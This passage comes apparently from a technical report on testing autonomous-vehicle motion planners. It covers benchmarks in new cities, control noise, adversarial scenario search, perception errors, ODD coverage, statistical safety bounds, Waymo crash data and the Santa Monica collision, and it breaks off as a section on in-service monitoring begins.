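The team cut the footage into 18-second episodes and let the planner take over one of the moving cars for the last 15 seconds. They discarded episodes in which the human driver caused a collision, left the road or barely moved, and a reviewer inspected the rest. The planners were not retrained for the 1,182 scenarios that remained. Of these, 490 came from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin.

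Under nuPlan's default thresholds, the human recordings scored only about 65, so the team loosened the thresholds until the recordings scored about 90. They lowered the minimum time to collision to 0.5 seconds and let a car stray 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m. A car 1.93 m wide could therefore drive entirely on the footpath and still pass, so the planners' high scores for staying on the road are weak evidence that they stayed on it. The looser thresholds probably also make the drop in scores from the familiar test set look smaller than it is.

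These are the results with replayed traffic:

| Planner | Familiar set | New cities | New cities: no at-fault collision | New cities: share of human driver's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.25% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.25% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.93% | 49% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 88.98% | 39% |
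| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.04% | 36% |

CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed comes mainly from progress. PDM-Closed scored zero in 33% of drives because it fell short of nuPlan's minimum progress, compared with 9% for CaRL. That difference is about as large as the gap between their scores.

In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions more often than CaRL (90.1% against 84.4%), but it drove much less and scored 20 points lower. Dividing collisions by the share of distance covered gives a rough collision rate, which is about the same for both planners in reactive traffic. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed's rate is about 1.7 times CaRL's.

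CaRL's overall 24-point lead over PDM-Closed also depends heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplied 41% of the scenarios. CaRL scored 74 there and PDM-Closed 27. Across the other four cities, CaRL's lead shrinks to 9 points, and in Munich both planners score about 57. Unfamiliar German road layouts cannot explain all the losses, because Diffusion Planner also lost 53 points in San Francisco. Crowds of pedestrians, local driving habits and flaws in the converted maps may all contribute, but the benchmark does not separate their effects.

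A second test in a new place ranks PDM-Closed much higher. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) scored released planners on 1,736 moments from a recorded downtown drive. PDM-Closed scored 0.88 out of 1, close to the human driver's 0.91, and the best learned planner scored 0.78. But this benchmark measures progress relative to PDM-Closed, so it cannot show that PDM-Closed is slow. It is also an open-loop test, so standing still has no consequences. The most common failure among the learned planners was driving into a stopped car ahead as a queue began to move.

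These are all research planners, so the scores do not describe any company's vehicles. The comparison also includes only one planner trained by reinforcement learning, which is too few to show that this kind of training makes a planner robust.

### Disturbed controls

Canevaro and colleagues also added random errors to the commanded acceleration and steering rate. In the first kind of noise, each time step gets a fresh error, like jitter in the controls. In the second kind, the error e carries over from step to step, as it would with a crosswind or misaligned wheels:

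e<sub>k+1</sub> = e<sub>k</sub> − θe<sub>k</sub>Δt + σ√Δt · z<sub>k</sub>

Here z<sub>k</sub> is a fresh random number, σ sets the strength and Δt is the time step. The constant θ, set to 2 per second, pulls the error back towards zero, so an error in one direction lasts about half a second.

For the same σ, the individual errors in this drift are typically half as large as those in the jitter, but they take longer to cancel out. At the strongest setting, with a 0.1-second step and no correction by the planner, jitter would typically change the car's speed by about 1.1 m/s over five seconds and drift by about 1.5 m/s. The scores on the familiar set with replayed traffic show the same order:

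| Planner | No noise | Strong jitter | Strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

In one drive with strong drift, Diffusion Planner slid away from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in its lane. A plausible reason is that CaRL was trained to recover from its own random actions.

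The team also ran the noise tests in the new cities. Strong drift lowered PDM-Closed's score by 22 points on the familiar set but only 7 in the new cities. The proportional loss was smaller there too, probably because many of those drives already scored zero. These results give little support to the team's conclusion that noise and new cities compound each other's effects.

The noise levels are standard stress settings, not measurements from a particular car. A developer should replace them with errors measured on its own vehicle, including the worst ones, before drawing conclusions about that vehicle.

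### Handmade hard cases

Ordinary recordings contain few crashed cars or blocked lanes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) 
added such obstacles to nuPlan scenarios, or moved the destination so that the car has to change lanes. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, is described in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* and has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. Jaywalking pedestrians start to cross as the car approaches, at places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them. Some of the other cars are assertive and do not brake until the planner's car has fully entered their lane.

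PDM-Closed's overall interPlan score of 42 breaks down as follows:

| Scenario type | PDM-Closed's score |
|---|---|
| Steering around a parked vehicle | 74 |
| Changing lanes (light, medium and heavy traffic) | 62 each |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 48 |
| Roadworks | 18 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Crash site | 0 |

PDM-Closed's score of 62 for lane changes is misleading, because it did not reach the required lane in any of the 30 scenarios. It earned its points by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that can change lanes reached the right lane 52% of the time but avoided collisions in only 80% of the scenarios. It sometimes pulled out in front of a fast car after predicting that the car would brake.

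The jaywalker scenarios exposed a fixable weakness in PDM-Closed. It compares possible speeds only two seconds ahead, and in two scenarios a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. The plain IDM planner, which has no such limit, scored 66.

With ten scenarios per type, one failure can change a type's score by ten points. Scores also differ between versions of the benchmark, so results are comparable only within one version. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) report that PDM-Closed scores 69.6 on what they call the full InterPlan and 41.8 on InterPlan10.

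### Searching for the most likely failure

Handmade cases contain only what their designers thought of. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls things that the planner cannot, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the sensors, and searches for a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), subject to s<sub>t</sub> ∈ E

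where s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance the algorithm chooses at each step, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The answer is the most probable chain of events that ends in a failure.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested an IDM-controlled car approaching a crosswalk at 11 m/s. Their algorithm received a small penalty for each unlikely movement or sensor error, and a penalty of at least 10,000 if the run ended without a collision, so it learned to cause a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

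One of the three set-ups revealed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road and so had very little time to brake. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that those collisions would not help a designer improve the car.

Which failure is most likely also depends on the probability model. Here the simulated pedestrian tends to keep walking in the same direction whatever the car does. Many real pedestrians would stop, so the failure ranked most likely in simulation may be rare on the road.

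A search of this kind also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes searches of a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. At first, all 25 failures found involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. When the researchers rewarded the algorithm for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, it found 15 caused by pedestrians, four caused by a car approaching a pedestrian, and six in which one car came too close to the other.

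In a separate experiment, a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set share of the time. This search produced a more useful case, in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

### Traffic trained to attack

Nie and colleagues base the search on a model, learned from recorded driving, that predicts how each car will move. They add a label that marks each car as background or attacker, then train the attackers to lower the planner's score. To measure how much each attacker contributes, the method reruns the scene with that car driving normally. At most two cars may attack, and the second joins only if the method predicts that it will make the situation harder for the planner.

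On a set of hard nuPlan scenarios, the attacks lowered the average score of seven planners from 70.2 to 67.5. Plan-R1, which the attackers had trained against, lost the most (4.2 points), and PDM-Closed lost 1.3. Most of the loss came from slower progress and shorter times to collision. PDM-Closed and PlanTF had slightly fewer collisions than in normal traffic, so this adversary was better at obstructing planners than at making them crash. More aggressive searches reduced planner performance further but produced less realistic traffic.

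The team also retrained Plan-R1 against the adversary, which raised its score from 77.5 to 80.1 on the hard scenarios with replayed traffic and from 41.0 to 45.9 on InterPlan10. Without the training terms that preserve normal driving, it would have scored 88.6 instead of 90.7 on ordinary reactive drives. A developer who trains a planner this way should test it with a different adversary, because the planner may have learned only how to handle the one it trained against.

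### Injected perception errors

A planner can also fail in ordinary traffic if the perception system gives it wrong information about that traffic. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test this without simulating sensors. A perception error model takes the true objects in the simulation and returns what a real perception system might have output.

Hanselmann and colleagues obtained the results above with a learned model that generates errors for the whole scene together, whereas simple error models disturb each object separately. The learned model can therefore also produce phantom objects, duplicates and errors that affect a whole row of parked cars. With typical errors from this model, the planner's three-second plan led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes. The team then searched for the most harmful errors while keeping each of the model's internal variables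 within a set number of standard deviations of its mean. The collision rate rose to 4.47% with a limit of one standard deviation, 5.27% with two and 6.20% with three.

The harmful errors were no larger overall than those of a real detector on the same recordings. This shows that the individual errors are plausible, but the search adjusts many variables at once, and the combination it finds could still be extremely rare. The test was also open-loop, so the planner could not correct its plan when the next detections arrived.

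Zhu and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with real detectors. The detectors came from other vehicles, and the team tested each one as released and again after adapting it to the new cameras. These are the results for two of the three detectors:

| Objects given to the planner | Detection accuracy (0 to 1) | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | Diffusion Planner: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
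| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| First detector, as released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| First detector, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Second detector, as released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Second detector, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |

Even with the detector that led to the fewest collisions, PDM-Closed collided almost twice as often as when it was given the true objects. The most accurate detector did not give the fewest collisions, so a developer cannot choose a detector by its accuracy score alone. Diffusion Planner often collided less with imperfect detections than with the true objects, perhaps because false objects made it slow down. It is a poor planner for judging detectors because it crashed so often even when given the true objects.

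Error models can also be part of the planner. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a planner that generates sensor errors likely to cause a collision, simulates what would follow, and chooses a trajectory that stays as far as possible from the worst outcomes.

### Is the failure plausible, and could the car have avoided it?

A search for low scores finds mistakes in the simulator as well as in the planner. Before building interPlan by hand, Hallgarten and colleagues looked for hard cases among the usual nuPlan drives and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

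| What went wrong | Drives |
|---|---|
| The car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object appeared suddenly | 7 |
| Simulated traffic drove unrealistically, such as through a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| The car hit a pedestrian who was following a recording | 6 |
| The car collided while merging with traffic that did not react | 4 |

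The first three rows account for 28 of the 51 drives, and the simulation may also have contributed to the last ten.

When a planner drives from camera images, the appearance of the simulated traffic can also cause a failure. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same planner had different closed-loop results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. A tester can check for this by rerunning the failed scenario with another rendering method.

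A tester can check whether a collision was avoidable by replacing the planner with a reference driver model (a mathematical model of a competent human driver) and replaying the same events. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, a model driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds needs about 14 m to stop and would also hit the pedestrian. At 8 m/s, the same driver would stop in just over 8 m and avoid the collision.

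The answer therefore depends on whether the car should already have slowed down for the crosswalk. The RSS fault rule can miss this because it covers the car's response only after the situation has become dangerous. Testers should start the replay several seconds before the pedestrian steps out, so that the model driver also sets the approach speed.

An unavoidable collision can still be worth recording. If pedestrians often step out that close to the vehicle on streets within the operational design domain (ODD), the developer may need a lower speed limit there, even though braking sooner would not have prevented the collision.

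### Covering the ODD with combinations

A search tends to concentrate on the situations where it finds failures most easily, so it can leave large parts of the ODD untested. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible, because even ten conditions with four values each give more than a million combinations.

A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of any two conditions, or any three or more if the tester chooses. For four conditions on the narrow street with the parked vehicle, five tests cover every pair of values, compared with 16 for every full combination:

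| Test | Light | Road | Oncoming driver | Hidden pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Holds speed | No |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Accelerates | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Accelerates | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Holds speed | Yes |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Accelerates | No |

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. Those figures are not specific to planners, and a failure may require more conditions at once. For example, the five tests above never combine a wet road at night with both an accelerating driver and a hidden pedestrian. Still, *ComOpT* (2021) used combination testing on Baidu's Apollo software and found cases in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn.

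Coverage also matters when developers collect scenarios from recorded driving. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, combine scenario categories, such as "cut-in", with tags that describe conditions from the ODD:

coverage = Σ<sub>L</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number the developer wants for each combination. Suppose n is 10, and the database has 500 cut-ins in rain, 40 cut-ins at night, 10 lane closures in rain and 2 lane closures at night. Coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 2)/40 = 80%. Each combination counts for at most 10 scenarios, so the extra cut-ins do not make up for the missing lane closures at night.

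Coverage depends on which tags and categories are chosen. De Gelder and colleagues extracted over 200,000 scenarios from recordings of German motorways and reached 100% coverage with n = 10. Their 18 tags described the type, position and movement of vehicles, so the figure does not show coverage of rain or darkness. A second measure, the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one category, was only about 75%. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise it to 100% without any new recordings.

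Coverage figures may also count a cut-in 5 m ahead and one 50 m ahead as the same scenario, and they include a test whether the planner passes or crashes. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds a check that each simulated scenario is valid as evidence, and combines coverage of single features and of pairs of features into one weighted figure. But that figure can be high even when an important combination is missing, so a list of the missing combinations is more useful to a reviewer. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes how to find scenarios that could occur but are absent from the test drives.

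There is also no agreement on how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) says there is no systematic way to decide how much coverage from combination testing is meaningful.

Covering arrays and searches work well together, as the 2018 paper on test generation proposes. The array fixes the conditions with a few distinct values, such as day or night, and a search then varies the continuous ones to look for failures. In test 5 above, the search could vary the oncoming driver's acceleration and starting distance. The array keeps the search from spending all its time in one part of the ODD, and the search tests more than one distance and acceleration within each combination of conditions.

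## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A covering array shows which combinations of conditions a developer has tested, but it doesn't show how often the planner would fail on the road. To decide whether a planner is ready for release, the developer needs a criterion for acceptable risk and a way to calculate whether the test results meet it.

### Four criteria for acceptable risk

| Criterion | What the planner has to achieve | Problem that can remain |
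|---|---|---|
| No unreasonable risk | An acceptable risk for each hazard, with no easily avoidable risk left in place | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
| Fewer crashes than the average human driver | A lower crash rate per mile across the ODD | A rare situation that the planner handles badly |
| At least as good as a reference driver model | No collision in any scenario where the model driver would avoid one | Danger that a more careful driver would have kept out of |
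| Positive balance of risks | Less total harm than the human driving it replaces | Harm that moves from one group of people to another |

A planner can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose it has half as many crashes per mile as human drivers but often fails to brake for cyclists coming out of side streets. It beats the human average and probably has a positive risk balance. But if an attentive person would have braked in time, it fails the comparison with a reference driver, and most people would call the risk unreasonable for the same reason.

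The human average is an easy benchmark to explain, but it is disputed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not make a vehicle "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar "way too low". Waymo, however, cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing slightly better-than-human vehicles early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the reply that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying the patients would have died anyway. More crash data would not settle this argument, because the RAND model is about total harm and the reply is about who may impose a risk on whom.

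A positive balance of risks depends on the number of miles driven as well as the crash rate. A robotaxi with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would lose that benefit if it drove 5.6 miles, counting those with nobody on board, for every human-driven mile it replaced. Total injuries can also fall while the risk to one group rises. If injuries to car occupants fall from 10 to 4 and injuries to pedestrians rise from 1 to 2, the total falls from 11 to 6, but pedestrians are worse off.

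Waymo's overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it sets acceptance criteria for different kinds of hazard. It says its crash statistics are not meant to define "safe enough". Putting acceptance criteria before crash statistics suits a planner because a developer can compare the planner with a reference driver before release, whereas crash rates are available only after the public has been exposed to it.

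### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a planner fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 cut-in tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.0003 per cut-in. If the vehicle meets one cut-in every 100 miles, that allows up to 3 failures per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles in the areas where it operates. Many failures would injure nobody, but a bound this high is still weak evidence of safety for a single type of scenario.

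To lower the bound to 0.1 failures per million miles, the developer needs 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the developer needs about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to reach the same target. Fixing the planner and rerunning the same tests does not restore the original bound, because the developer has adjusted the planner to those tests.

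The tests also have to resemble the cut-ins on the road and be independent of each other. If the 10,000 tests are 100 small variations on each of 100 recorded cut-ins, the planner may pass or fail each group as a whole. The effective number of tests is then closer to 100, and the bound is 3%, or one failure every 3,300 miles.

### Miles without a death

The same rule applies to miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatality rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.2, a fleet would have to drive

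3 / (1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) = 250 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The figure is 273 million miles at the low end of the range and 214 million at the high end. One death raises the 250 million to about 395 million.

Driving 250 million miles without a death is a hard test to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance.

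The mileage needed also depends on which human rate is used for comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' data for surface streets in four urban areas, human drivers had 0.022 vehicles in fatal crashes per million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet matches that rate takes 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

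Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that, at its deployment rate at the time, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death. The fleet has since grown and now covers about 50 million miles a quarter, or 250 million in 15 months. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its total reached 271.3 million three months later. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

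### Combining scenarios into a rate per mile

Scenario tests give failures per encounter, so the developer has to multiply each result by how often the vehicle meets that scenario:

failures per mile = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the number of encounters with scenario i per mile and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of failure in each. With illustrative figures:

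| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Failures per encounter | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Parked vehicle with oncoming traffic | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.4 |

Hidden pedestrians account for about one in 750 encounters but half of the failures. If they are three times as common near schools, the total there doubles to 0.8. To estimate injuries, the developer multiplies the failures in each row by the probability that a failure injures someone, which will be much higher in the last row.

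The encounter rates depend partly on the planner. A planner that leaves long gaps will meet more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did, so the developer should measure the rates with the planner driving. The sum also needs an allowance for situations that fit no category, which made up about a quarter of the recorded time in de Gelder and colleagues' motorway data.

If the developer adds three separate 95% upper bounds, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in the total, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each bound, which raises the rule-of-three bound from 3/n to 4.1/n.

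### Importance sampling

Most simulated cut-ins are easy and reveal nothing. Importance sampling runs the dangerous ones more often than they occur on the road, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The estimate is

p = (1/n) Σ (f(x<sub>i</sub>) / g(x<sub>i</sub>)), summed over the runs that failed

where f is how often situation x occurs on the road and g is how often it occurs in the tests.

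Suppose 1% of cut-ins are very close, and the planner fails in one in 1,000 of those and never in the others. The true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to produce ten failures. If 80% of the test runs are close cut-ins, 12,500 runs should be enough, an eightieth as many. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125, and the estimate is 10 × 0.0125/12,500, which is again 1 in 100,000.

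Suppose the planner also fails in one in 50,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it mispredicts motorcycles. The true failure probability is then about 3 in 100,000. The tests include only 2,500 ordinary cut-ins, so there is a 95% chance that none fails and the estimate stays at a third of the true value. If one does fail, its weight is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, and the estimate jumps to about 14 times the true value. A developer who dismissed that failure as an outlier would discard the only evidence of the second weakness.

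The method therefore works best when the developer already knows roughly where the planner fails. A new version may fail somewhere else, so a sampling scheme tuned to the old version can make an update look safer than it is. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of f. If close cut-ins make up 3% of the total in a new city instead of 1%, their contribution triples. An adversarial search can help find the dangerous region, but its failure count does not give a failure rate.

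### Reference driver models

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. When another vehicle cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

v<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v<sub>rel</sub> is the closing speed. The rule applies if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In Shinde and colleagues' cut-in, with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the system would have to avoid a crash at any closing speed below 13.8 m/s.

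The regulation's guidance also describes a model of an attentive human driver. The model driver notices a cut-in when the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after a further 0.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver needs about 21 m to avoid a collision after noticing the cut-in. The driver would therefore avoid a collision after a cut-in at 25 m but not at 15 m, so a planner that collides in the 25 m case has done worse than the model.

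Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") represents a sober driver who is already watching the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The timing of the modeled driver's response depends on when the scene stops matching what the driver expected. This lets the model handle more kinds of conflict than a fixed reaction time would, but analysts have to judge when the surprise begins. A fixed reaction time is cruder but easier for a regulator to check.

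NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road conflict, is suitable for comparing single scenarios but not crash rates. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive in this way, so there is no NIEON crash rate to compare with.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

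The difference amounts to about a quarter of a second. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the extra 2 m in that time. A small change in the model's assumed response would therefore change the comparison considerably, and Waymo's post gives the result without the calculation or a range.

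A more basic objection is that the comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children in the area. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal crash investigator, the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It was passing a queue of five stopped vehicles when the girl got out of the last one and ran between two of them. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

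By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph, assuming the same braking and that she appeared at the same distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph before the impact took a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, whereas stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225.

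Waymo may therefore be right that its car braked sooner than an attentive person would have, but NHTSA's question remains open. The planner is responsible for choosing a speed beside a row of vehicles that could hide a child. A comparison in which the model driver also approaches at 17 mph cannot test that choice. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

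### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. They compare its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, weighted by where Waymo's cars drive. Crashes count regardless of fault. The published reductions imply these counts:

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
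|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not uncertainty in the human rate. The injury benchmark corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. In the top row, Waymo leaves out crashes for which it could not get a police report in time. Two additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

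Results for a single city can look stronger than they are. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which appears in the figures as a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's own researchers did much of the earlier work, which critics objected to. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reported that the independent researchers he interviewed were unconvinced that robotaxis crash less than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's serious-injury rate was about a tenth of the human rate, but accepted that outside analysis would be more credible.

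Teoh and colleagues provided such an analysis in July 2026 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, which they compared with police-reported crashes over 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways:

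| Type of crash | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a cyclist | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall reduction is well established, but the cyclist result rests on three crashes and is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase. Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective. About half of the Waymo vehicles had nobody on board, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. The study also depends on Waymo's own mileage figures. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

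For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while Teoh and colleagues cover a wider area that includes Oakland. Both studies find an effect in the same direction, but the exact percentage for one city depends heavily on the comparison group.

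The result can also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Miller (2026) disputes a report that found Waymos had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with taxis or ride-hailing drivers. It does cite an insurance study covering 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In that study, Waymo's rate of bodily-injury claims was 92% below the rate for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below the rate for recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

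### From the fleet to the planner

Crash records cover the whole vehicle, so the fleet's crash rate is only an upper limit on the rate of crashes caused by the planner. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Late perception or poor control may have caused some of those 10. The limit also applies only to the same vehicle in the same ODD, because the planner could do worse with noisier sensors or a weaker checker.

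Fleet data can miss planning mistakes that a checker or another driver corrected, and may not show what caused a crash. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS results suggest that the other vehicle usually hit the Waymo. Some of those drivers were probably following too closely, but the planner may have braked needlessly in others, and the totals do not separate these cases. A fleet with a low average crash rate can also fail in specific situations, as Waymo's did around school buses in Austin. NTSB is investigating that behaviour, which led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025.

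A software update weakens the evidence further because earlier versions drove most of the miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, since each release alone has too few. Suppose a new release drives 25 million miles, which takes six or seven weeks at the fleet's mid-2026 pace. At the past rate, Waymo would expect 0.3 serious-injury crashes. If the update doubled the risk, Waymo would expect 0.6, and the most likely count would still be zero. Doubling the risk would also raise injury crashes of all kinds from about 17 to 34, which would be noticeable, but a 20% increase, to 20 crashes, could easily be due to chance.

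The long record provides some evidence of how well Waymo screens its releases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% over 271.3 million. This consistency suggests that Waymo has mostly kept bad versions off the road, but it cannot establish that the next version is good, so the new planner needs its own scenario results. A developer can reuse old results only where the change could not have affected them. That is hard to confirm for a retrained network, since Li, Liu and colleagues found that even a different random seed changed how a planner drove.

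## Monitoring the planner in service and controlling software changes

Testing before release misses some of a planner's mistakes, and each software update can introduce new ones. The developer therefore has to monitor the planner after launch by choosing indicators, detecting events and finding their causes. If a repair will take too long, the developer restricts where or when the vehicles drive. Engineers then fix the software, validate it, release it in stages and check that the fix works on the road.

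Waymo's recall filings document this procedure in detail. A company begins a US recall by formally reporting a safety defect to NHTSA, and it must do so even if it repairs the cars with a software update. The filings give the dates when Waymo found and acted on each problem.

### Choosing indicators

Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has made the planner worse, so a developer needs to count more common events as well:

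| Indicator | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|
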